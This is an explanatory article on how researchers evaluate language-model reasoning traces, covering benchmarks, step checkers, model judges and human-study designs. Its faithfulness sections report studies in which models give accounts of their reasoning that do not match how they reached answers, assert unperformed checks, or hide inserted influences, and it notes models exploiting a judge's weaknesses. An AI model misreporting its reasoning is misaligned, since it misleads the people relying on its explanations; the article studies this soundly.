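# Evaluating language-model reasoning with human participants: combining their reports with quantitative scores

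## What is being judged when people evaluate a model's reasoning?

Many language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write intermediate text before they give an answer. In it, they restate the problem, calculate, or try an approach and drop it. This text is the reasoning trace, whether the user sees all of it, a summary or nothing. Developers first encouraged models to write traces because doing so improves performance on problems with several steps. People now also read traces to check an answer or decide whether to rely on it.

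Researchers can evaluate a model's reasoning by scoring its output automatically, asking people to rate or describe it, or measuring what people achieve with its help. Specialists in natural-language processing have mostly scored answers on benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with known solutions, while those in human–computer interaction have mostly studied users. Their results often disagree, partly because "good reasoning" covers several properties.

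A word problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic, makes these properties easy to separate. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half of the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? Suppose a model writes the following trace:

1. Betty has half of $100, which is $50.
2. Her grandparents give twice $15, which is $30.
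3. Her family therefore gives $15 + $30 = $55.
4. Altogether she has $50 + $15 + $30 = $95.
5. She needs $100 − $95 = $5 more.

Step 3 is wrong, because 15 and 30 make 45. Step 4 goes back to the separate amounts, so the mistake never reaches the answer. Whether this model reasons well depends on which of five questions one has in mind:

- Is the final answer right? Yes, it is $5.
- Is each step valid? No, step 3 contains a false sum.
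- Is the trace faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer? The text alone cannot settle this.
- Can a reader follow it? Probably, though step 3 may send a careful reader back to look for the extra $10.
- Does it help someone reach a sound conclusion? That depends on the reader. Someone who notices step 3 may reject a correct answer, and someone who misses it may carry the $55 into another calculation.

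### Right answers and wrong steps

Real traces sometimes combine a correct answer with a faulty step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 traces that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 difficult physics questions. The researchers planted no errors. They found 130 traces with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but a false step before it. Scoring only the answers would count those 24 as successes, about 16% of all traces with a right answer.

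Other collections give higher figures. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark of older models on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unsupported by that text still ended in the right answer. These percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks, models and definitions of an error differ. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the steps in a trace depend on one another, offers an explanation for the pattern. It found that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer. Many occurred while the model was exploring a direction it later abandoned. Betty's $55 is another error that the final answer does not depend on.

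A model can also reach a right answer without much reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model trained on thousands of GSM8K-style problems may solve another by completing a familiar pattern, and that a model trained on the test problem itself may reproduce the solution.

Judging the steps is harder than judging the answer, because "valid" needs a definition. Yeadon and colleagues counted a step as an error if it committed to a false claim. They did not count a plausible claim with an incomplete justification, or an approach that the model tried correctly and then dropped. Even with rules like these, expert annotators in their pilot agreed far more often on whether a trace contained an error than on which step contained it. Lee and Hockenmaier divide the quality of a step into four criteria, which Betty's problem can illustrate:

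- Groundedness is fit with the question. A step that put the wallet's price at $120 would fail it.
- Validity is freedom from errors of inference or calculation. The $55 fails it.
- Coherence means that earlier steps have supplied whatever a step needs. A step that subtracted an unexplained $42 would fail it.
- Utility is the step's contribution to the correct answer. A step can be true and still contribute nothing.

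### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Much later work relies on this distinction.

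In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer is right, the method is valid, and hardly any reader would doubt the account, but it does not describe what happened inside the model. The model gave this account after the fact, not in a reasoning trace, but the researchers saw a similar gap in traces. When working out the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation of which they could find no internal sign. Their tools capture only a fraction of a model's computation, so failing to find a calculation is weaker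 evidence than finding the two paths used for addition. A trace may also report exactly what the model relied on and still be wrong, as Nwadike and colleagues observe.

Readers can judge plausibility directly because it is the text's effect on them, but they cannot judge faithfulness this way because it is a relation between the text and a computation they have never seen. Two models could print the same five steps about Betty's wallet when one had used those steps and the other had recalled the answer, and readers could not tell which was which, however carefully they read. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people who understood a model well enough to judge its explanation would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness.

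They also think it doesn't help to measure how well people perform with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its decisions. When the system is right, it highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the system when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

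Evidence about faithfulness has to come from experiments on the model. Nwadike and colleagues describe a simple one, in which a researcher changes a step that ought to matter and checks whether the answer changes. If the researcher replaced Betty's $30 with $20 and the model still answered $5, the written steps would seem to have played no part in producing the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test measures faithfulness only indirectly, under its own assumptions, and different tests can lead to different conclusions.

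The gap matters more if training widens it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training models on human approval may favour convincing explanations over accurate ones. This was a conjecture about the models of the time, not an experimental result, but it is a reason not to assume that a persuasive trace shows how the model reached its answer.

The word "faithfulness" causes confusion because it has two meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the model's internal process from faithfulness to the input, meaning agreement with the material the user supplied. *GRACE* uses the input sense. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) in effect do too in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, where participants rated "faithfulness" by saying whether a trace had major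 gaps and whether it fitted the facts provided. Readers can answer both questions, but their answers give no information about the model's internal process.

Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, reviewed 258 papers about language models from CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. They found that user studies mostly assessed whole responses for usefulness and plausibility and paid little attention to individual steps. Only one of the papers explicitly evaluated faithfulness.

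### Following a trace and using it

A trace can be correct and still tiring to read. *ReTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for displaying traces, includes one that the model DeepSeek-R1 produced for the problem about Betty's wallet. The trace reaches the correct answer, $5, within about ten lines. It then continues for more than twenty, recalculating the sum, returning to the question and setting up an equation, and gets the same result each time.

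Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning trace and asked people to rate the traces. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but readers rated those traces lowest. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, readers gave these traces 3.46 out of 5, against 4.84 for short traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

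Ease of reading is also different from usefulness to the reader. Sun uses "utility" only for whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Lee and Hockenmaier use the same word for a step's contribution to the model's answer. To find out whether a trace has utility in Sun's sense, researchers need to give people a task to do with it.

### Numbers, words and their sources

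Evidence about reasoning can come from participants or from machines, and it can take the form of numbers or words.

| | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| From participants | Ratings of trust or clarity; errors found; problems solved | Written comments; interviews; thinking aloud |
| From machines | Answer accuracy; scores from a model judge (a language model prompted to grade output) | A model judge's written critique; an automatic summary of a trace |

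The left-hand and right-hand columns do not separate objective measures from subjective ones, as the top-left cell shows. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." Answers ran from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. This is a Likert item, a statement or question with a short, ordered set of responses. Researchers can average the numerical responses and test them for significance, but each response is still a self-report, a record of what a person says about their own attitude. The numbers also give only an order. The step from 2 to 3 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5, and two people may mean different things by 4.

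Participants can also supply a performance measure, which records what they did and compares it with a known answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, collected both performance measures and self-reports. They placed known mistakes in some traces and checked whether participants picked out the faulty step. They also asked participants whether they would verify the reasoning before using it. The answer to that question is a self-report, even though it concerns behaviour, because a person can promise to check and then not do so.

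Participants' ratings and their measured performance can favour different explanations, so a researcher who relies only on ratings may choose the one that leaves more mistakes unnoticed. Buçinca and colleagues had people judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI. Participants recognised the AI's mistakes better when its explanations gave similar examples, but they trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients.

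Performance measures also have weaknesses, including the choice of task and the answer key. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, and the results did not carry over to real decision-making. Predicting an AI's decision requires people to attend to its explanation, which they can ignore when making their own decision. Even a simple count of right answers relies on someone's judgement of what is right. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

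### Two ways of being in the loop

"Human in the loop" can describe two different roles, one of which is evaluating finished output. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 generate all their traces in advance, so that participants could compare formats on the same problems and the researchers knew where every planted error was. They acknowledge that participants therefore could not ask follow-up questions, request another explanation or revise their views through dialogue.

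In the other role, people work with the model during the evaluation. A participant could ask where Betty's $55 came from, and the model might then correct the sum or offer a fluent justification of it. The researchers' results therefore depend on both the model's output and the participant's questions, and two participants may never see the same text. This is closer to everyday use, but it makes a good or bad result harder to attribute to the model alone. The meal study falls between the two roles because participants made decisions with the AI's help, but its advice did not respond to anything they said.

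### How studies compare conditions

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one of the versions being compared. Bhambri and colleagues recruited 25 people for each of four kinds of trace and gave every group the same five questions and answers, so no one's rating of one kind could affect their rating of another. The risk is that the groups differ to begin with, for instance because the readers in one are more patient.

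The standard protection against this is to assign participants to versions at random, so that differences in skill or attitude tend to even out across groups. The balance improves as the groups get larger, but groups of 25 can still differ noticeably by chance.

In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every version and serves as their own comparison, so a habitually generous rater is generous to all of them. The drawback is that order matters, because participants tire, learn, and become familiar with a problem they see repeatedly. Lim and colleagues, who used this design with 50 participants and six formats, therefore randomised the order of the formats. The study of *ReTrace*, which had three conditions, used a balanced Latin square, a schedule that places each condition equally often in each position. Both methods spread the effects of order evenly across the conditions but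 do not remove them.

Researchers can also combine the designs. In the meal study, one group received no AI advice, another only recommendations, and a third recommendations with explanations. Everyone in the third group saw both types of explanation, one in each half of the session. This let Buçinca and colleagues compare how the same people responded to each type, while the group without advice showed how well people decided on their own.

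## What do automatic scores of reasoning measure?

Once researchers have set up an automatic metric, they can apply it to thousands of traces without paying anyone to read them. Some metrics score only the answer, while others score the written steps. Tests of faithfulness measure how the model behaves when a researcher changes its input.

### Matching the final answer

Answer accuracy is the share of questions on which a model's final answer matches an answer key. A program extracts each answer and compares it with the key, either character by character or with algebra software that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. The trace about Betty's wallet gets full marks because its final answer is $5.

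This method ignores the steps, and it needs questions whose answers are short and hard to guess. A model that guesses at random gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) used problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and kept only the 215 out of 326 whose answers were not easy to guess. Proofs usually have no short answer to match, so researchers have to judge the argument itself.

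### Scoring each step

A step metric divides the trace into steps and scores each one. ROSCOE, an early collection of such metrics, appeared in 2023. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, it counted a step as valid if it did not contradict the steps before it, and used existing entailment models, which are trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But a step can be wrong without contradicting anything earlier, as Betty's $55 is. On a later benchmark of commonsense reasoning, an entailment model did well at checking steps against supplied facts but scored more than 10 points below prompted language models at judging validity.

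Another method measures how much a step helps in predicting the answer. A researcher trains one model to predict the answer *a* from the question *q* alone, and another to predict it from the question and the step *t*. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the answer:

score = log P(*a* given *q* and *t*) − log P(*a* given *q*)

If a step raises the probability of "$5" from 0.2 to 0.8, a fourfold increase, it scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The score measures utility, so a false step can score well if it makes the right answer easier to predict.

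Trained step checkers, called process reward models, are language models with an extra output that gives each step a number. To produce their training labels, people can mark each step as valid or invalid, or a program can have a model continue from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If a model continuing from Betty's step 3 reached the right answer, $5, nine times out of ten, the program would label the step 0.9, but a person would mark it invalid. Lee and Hockenmaier report that checkers trained on program-generated labels were significantly worse at spotting invalid steps than checkers built from the same model and trained on human labels.

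*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested step checkers on recent, mostly open-ended olympiad problems. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked support or built on an earlier mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained checker, had scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark, but scored 37.3 on the new problems.

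The weaker checkers failed because they accepted nearly every step. To expose this, Pandit and colleagues combined the share of correct steps that a checker accepts (*A*) with the share of incorrect steps that it rejects (*R*). Balanced accuracy is the average of *A* and *R*. Balanced F1 is 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), which is low whenever either rate is low. A checker that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% but a balanced F1 of zero. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a balanced F1 of 24.7%, which imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 14% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5, the best of the 29 checkers at this task, scored about 86% on both measures.

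Lee and Hockenmaier point out that in long traces, existing metrics can give a low score to a step in which the model corrects itself, because the correction contradicts what came before. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) scored the structure of the trace instead. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of connected steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps marked this way.

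Feng and colleagues generated 16 traces per question with each of ten models and compared traces only with others for the same question, so that differences in difficulty could not explain the results. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. The length of the trace and the share of it spent on rechecking predicted correctness less consistently. When the researchers generated 64 traces per problem and chose the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy on a mathematics competition improved by up to 10%. The fraction helps to predict a right answer, but it does not show that any step is valid, because a model that follows one wrong idea to the end without abandoning anything also scores zero, the best possible score.

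### Model judges

A model judge receives a problem, a solution and instructions for marking, and returns a grade, often with written reasons. Researchers may also give the judge a correct solution and a rubric, which lists what earns or loses marks. Model judges can grade proofs and essays that no answer key covers, but researchers first need to compare the judges' grades with those of experts.

The percentage of matching grades can mislead. If two markers each pass 90% of solutions at random, they will still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

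κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When marks lie on a scale, researchers often use a weighted version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

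Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.76. Even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, none of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, a level that some researchers accept for automated marking in education. Without those aids, the best model reached 0.53. Some models marked the faulty solutions too generously. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 marks too many on average. When the researchers had it argue for every possible mark and then compare the arguments, its kappa rose from about 0.46 to 0.63. That method needs a correct solution, so it would not work for a new theorem.

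A model judge can also match the experts' overall pass rate while disagreeing with them about individual proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest rate among seven model judges. However, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed and accepted 39.6% of those they had failed. In every 1,000 proofs, that is about 83 good ones rejected and 128 bad ones accepted, and these errors mostly cancel out in the overall pass rate.

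GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, still accepted 38.0% of the proofs that experts had failed. Giving it a stricter rubric did not help. Its marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 with the original rubric and 0.67 with the stricter one. Judges tended to be too generous in combinatorics, but some were too harsh in complex analysis, apparently because they penalised proofs for omitting steps that specialists take for granted.

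*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, gives more encouraging results. Model judges and experts decided whether a response met each item on a detailed rubric. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well (κ of about 0.60) as two experts agreed with each other (0.59). This may be easier than marking a proof, since the rubric lists what to look for.

Judges can also be cheap. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a correct proof and a rubric. Two of three cheap models agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Requiring all three cheap models to pass a proof gave the fewest false passes, but human graders had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three passed.

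An average can hide large differences between questions. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared grades from o3-mini, an older model, with those of human assistants. The model agreed with a graduate assistant on every submission for one part of the coursework. For another part, it agreed on only a third of submissions, while two human assistants agreed on 93%. A judge that has done well on one set of questions therefore needs checking again on a different set.

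### Biases of model judges

Some of a judge's errors come from features of the answers that are unrelated to the reasoning. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models compare pairs of answers that deserved a tie. One answer might be longer, for example, or use headings and bullet points instead of plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it chose the other. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the answer with the feature.

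| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of these pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This preference could affect comparisons of reasoning traces, because one model may write in numbered steps and another in paragraphs.

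The order in which the judge saw the answers had almost no effect in Soumik's study, with scores of 0.04 at most. Earlier research had found order to be a serious problem. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that some still changed their choice when the order changed. Length affected these judges even more.

It is harder to establish whether judges favour their own output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores. Gonzalez and colleagues could account for quality because experts had graded the same proofs. They found that judging a model from the same family shifted the score by a negligible amount, between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. These two results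 concern different models and tasks, and only Gonzalez and colleagues' analysis uses expert grades to separate favouritism from quality.

*BiasScope* (2026) describes a bias in which a judge overlooks a fallacy in the reasoning when the conclusion is correct. A judge with this bias would pass Betty's trace despite the $55. Developers also use model judges to reward models during training, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using the same family of judge for the final evaluation makes the test circular. A model that has learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses would get high marks from that judge.

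A judge's written comments can show what went wrong as well as how often. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that groups such comments into recurring problems and counts them. When GPT-4o judged answers to GSM8K problems by Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, the tool found calculation errors in 13.2% of the answers and misunderstood questions in 11.8%. These figures are based on GPT-4o's comments, so they include any errors it reported wrongly and leave out any it missed. Twelve AI practitioners and researchers who tried the tool rated it on a Likert scale, giving it an average of 4.25 for saving time but 3.83 for trustworthiness.

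### Formal proof checkers

To use a formal proof checker, a person or a model writes a claim and its proof in a specialised language such as Lean. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of the language. The result therefore does not depend on anyone's opinion of the argument, or on the confident wording and neat formatting that can sway a model judge. In 2026, such checkers settled the correctness of major mathematical results without a human grader.

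The guarantee covers only the claim as written in the formal language. Lean would reject 15 + 30 = 55 and accept a proof that 100 − 50 − 15 − 30 = 5, but a person still has to decide whether that equation represents the story about Betty. As Gonzalez and colleagues note, preparing problems in formal language takes so much work that it limits the size of datasets. Much everyday reasoning, such as weighing a diagnosis, has no agreed formal version.

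The checker also doesn't examine how the model found the proof. A model may write pages of false starts in ordinary language before it produces a proof that Lean accepts, and the result doesn't show whether the reasoning in those pages was sound.

### Tests of faithfulness

A trace may pass all of these checks and still be unfaithful, so researchers also change prompts or traces and see how this affects the answer.

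Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary questions, without planting hints or editing what the models wrote. They prepared 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", with exactly one "yes" answer per pair. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its trace gave the sensible reason that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When the researchers reversed the question, it usually answered "no" again, but now the trace gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of the traces might accept it, but together they suggest that something other than the stated reasons influenced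 the answer.

Models also make random mistakes, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

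The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was much lower for DeepSeek-R1 (0.37%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.14%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (0.04%, or two pairs). All of these models are now old. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so small differences between the lowest rates may mean little.

Another possible explanation is that changing the wording led the models to recall different facts. This cannot explain every case, because in 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the argument changed while the recalled facts stayed the same. A low rate of unfaithful pairs does not prove that a model's traces are faithful, since a model could answer both questions consistently and still write a trace that had little to do with how it reached its answers.

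The same researchers found unfaithful steps in reasoning that reached correct answers to Putnam problems. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* above 1, though the trace contained no such examination. Its answer, *n* = 1, was correct. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, the model classified it as illogical.

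In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, that almost always included one particular name. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace telling it to leave that name out, giving either a mild reason or an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. With the extreme reason, the share of DeepSeek-R1's lists that included the expected name fell from 99.7% to 26.4%. For two Qwen models, it fell to about 8%.

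The text in a trace can therefore change the answer. This does not show that traces normally determine answers, because the inserted sentences were unusually direct and the questions had no correct answer to counteract their influence.

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the name was missing. After an extreme reason, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned that reason in 5.1% of its replies, and the Qwen models did so in 1.0% and 17.9%. The models usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to include a variety of fields. With mild reasons, however, the larger Qwen model acknowledged the influence 70.9% of the time. Researchers therefore cannot use a model's trace and its later explanation of its answer to confirm each other.

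These experiments show patterns across many questions, but they cannot confirm that any single trace is trustworthy. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for finding reasons to distrust an answer than for proving it sound.

### When benchmarks and clinicians agree

Despite these weaknesses, automatic scores can lead to the same conclusion as expert judgement. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two specialised tools for doctors (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI).

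EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study that began with 500 questions from two medical benchmarks and used a panel of three AI models to assess the answers. Gemini led on the medical licensing exam questions with 97.4%, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, both specialised medical tools. On realistic healthcare conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while the specialised tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

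Peer reviewers objected that the benchmark answers might have been in the general models' training data. In response, the researchers collected 100 questions that doctors had actually asked. Three physicians from a panel of twelve judged each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for this result, because the new questions did not come from the public benchmarks.

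The same group of systems did better on both kinds of evidence, but the two could still differ on individual answers, and neither covered the reasoning traces. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that the physicians may also have rated the general models higher for their fluent, conversational style. OpenEvidence has called for a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, while Oermann stands by the study. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence first, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

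The comparison also did not measure what doctors did with the answers or what happened to patients. Good answers may not be enough, since in a separate medical trial, people using the models did not match the models' high scores.

### What the scores leave out

None of these automatic scores measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, check it or use it. A metric that is useful to developers may even give higher scores to reasoning that people find harder to follow, as Bhambri and colleagues found with DeepSeek-R1's traces.

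How much explanation is enough depends partly on the reader. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step in a science dataset, "A part of something is present in that something," which one group of researchers labelled necessary and another did not. A beginner may need a step that an expert finds tedious. Researchers can ask a model judge to predict how clear a trace would be to a beginner, but they would need beginners to test the prediction. Likewise, a step checker that catches Betty's $55 shows that the error can be found, but doesn't show whether a person reading the trace would notice it.

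## How much depends on the way participants are asked?

Researchers can ask readers to score a trace, choose between traces, or explain in their own words what they make of one. The form of the question affects how long readers take and how much they agree with each other, and it can change which model ranks highest.

### Six ways of asking

Six common formats could all apply to the trace about Betty's wallet:

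| Format | What a participant might do | How the responses become a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Score the trace's clarity from 1 to 5 | Average each model's scores |
| Pairwise choice | Choose the clearer of two traces | Count wins, or fit a statistical model |
| Best-worst scaling | Pick the clearest and the least clear of four traces | Subtract "worst" picks from "best" picks |
| Yes or no on a criterion | Answer "Is every step valid?" | Count the "yes" answers |
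| Written comments | Type what helped or confused them | They don't, unless researchers first sort the comments into categories |
| Interview | Explain their judgements to a researcher | As for written comments |

In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) describe the trade-off between ratings and pairwise choices. A few ratings quickly show roughly how good an item is, but they don't distinguish well between items of similar quality. A choice between two items doesn't depend on how each person uses a rating scale, but it doesn't show how good either item is in absolute terms, so one of two traces still wins when both contain Betty's false sum.

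The number of pairs also grows quickly. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and 20 texts make 190. Researchers can avoid showing every pair by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes. The model gives each item a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how likely one item is to beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength of A − strength of B)))

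Two items of equal strength each win half the time, and an item whose strength is 1.1 higher wins about 75% of the time. The model is fitted by finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, the model ranks A above D even though nobody compared them. *UI-Bench* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, used this method to rank more than 50 models from over 240,000 choices.

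Best-worst scaling gets more information from each response. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) points out that one response about four items settles five of the six possible pairs. If a reader picks A as the clearest trace and D as the least clear, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which used the method to measure how intense praise was, gives the usual formula:

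score = (times picked as most − times picked as least) / times shown

If a trace appeared eight times, and participants picked it as clearest five times and as least clear once, it would score 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Researchers can also combine formats. Goldberger and Rudi suggest using ratings to find promising items and then pairwise choices to rank them. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, listeners first made an overall choice between two recordings. The software locked that choice before showing six detailed questions, so listeners could not revise it to match their later answers.

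### One study of all six

Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tried all six formats on the same texts. They had four models that are now old (GPT-4, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Luminous Base) answer the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" from a short passage on their organisation's intranet. Each model wrote 20 answers, of which the researchers kept one good and one bad, making eight texts in total.

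Twenty people took part, five for each of the four formats that produce numbers. They judged the texts' honesty and comprehensibility, and most also judged eight narrower criteria, such as correctness and fluency. Everyone could type comments and gave an interview afterwards, which the researchers transcribed and coded by theme.

The total scores put the models in this order:

| Place | Direct rating | Yes or no | Pairwise choice | Best-worst scaling |
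|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| 2 | Llama | Llama | Luminous | Mistral |
| 3 | Luminous | Luminous | Llama | Llama |
| 4 | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral | Luminous |

GPT-4 came first under every format. Popp and colleagues write that Mistral always came last, but it came second in their best-worst scaling scores, at −6, ahead of Llama at −15 and Luminous at −23.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of models that two formats put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. Direct rating and best-worst scaling both place GPT-4 above the other three models and Llama above Luminous, so they agree on four pairs. They disagree on the other two, Mistral and Llama, and Mistral and Luminous. Tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.

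Popp and colleagues call this a moderate correlation, but it means very little with only four models, because two random orderings would agree at least this well 37.5% of the time. Pairwise choice and best-worst scaling agreed on the three pairs of models that include GPT-4 and disagreed on the other three, which gives a tau of 0.

A different group of five people used each format, so it is hard to say how much of the variation came from the formats. Under direct rating, the three lower-rated models averaged between 2.72 and 2.89 out of 5, so one generous or strict participant could have changed their order.

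GPT-4's first place depended a lot on the choice of texts. Under direct rating, the good answers from Luminous, Llama and Mistral all scored higher than either of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 had the highest average because its bad answer still made sense. Luminous's bad answer was only the letters A to E, and Mistral's repeated one phrase about "harmonicity" until it ran out of space.

### Time, cost and validity

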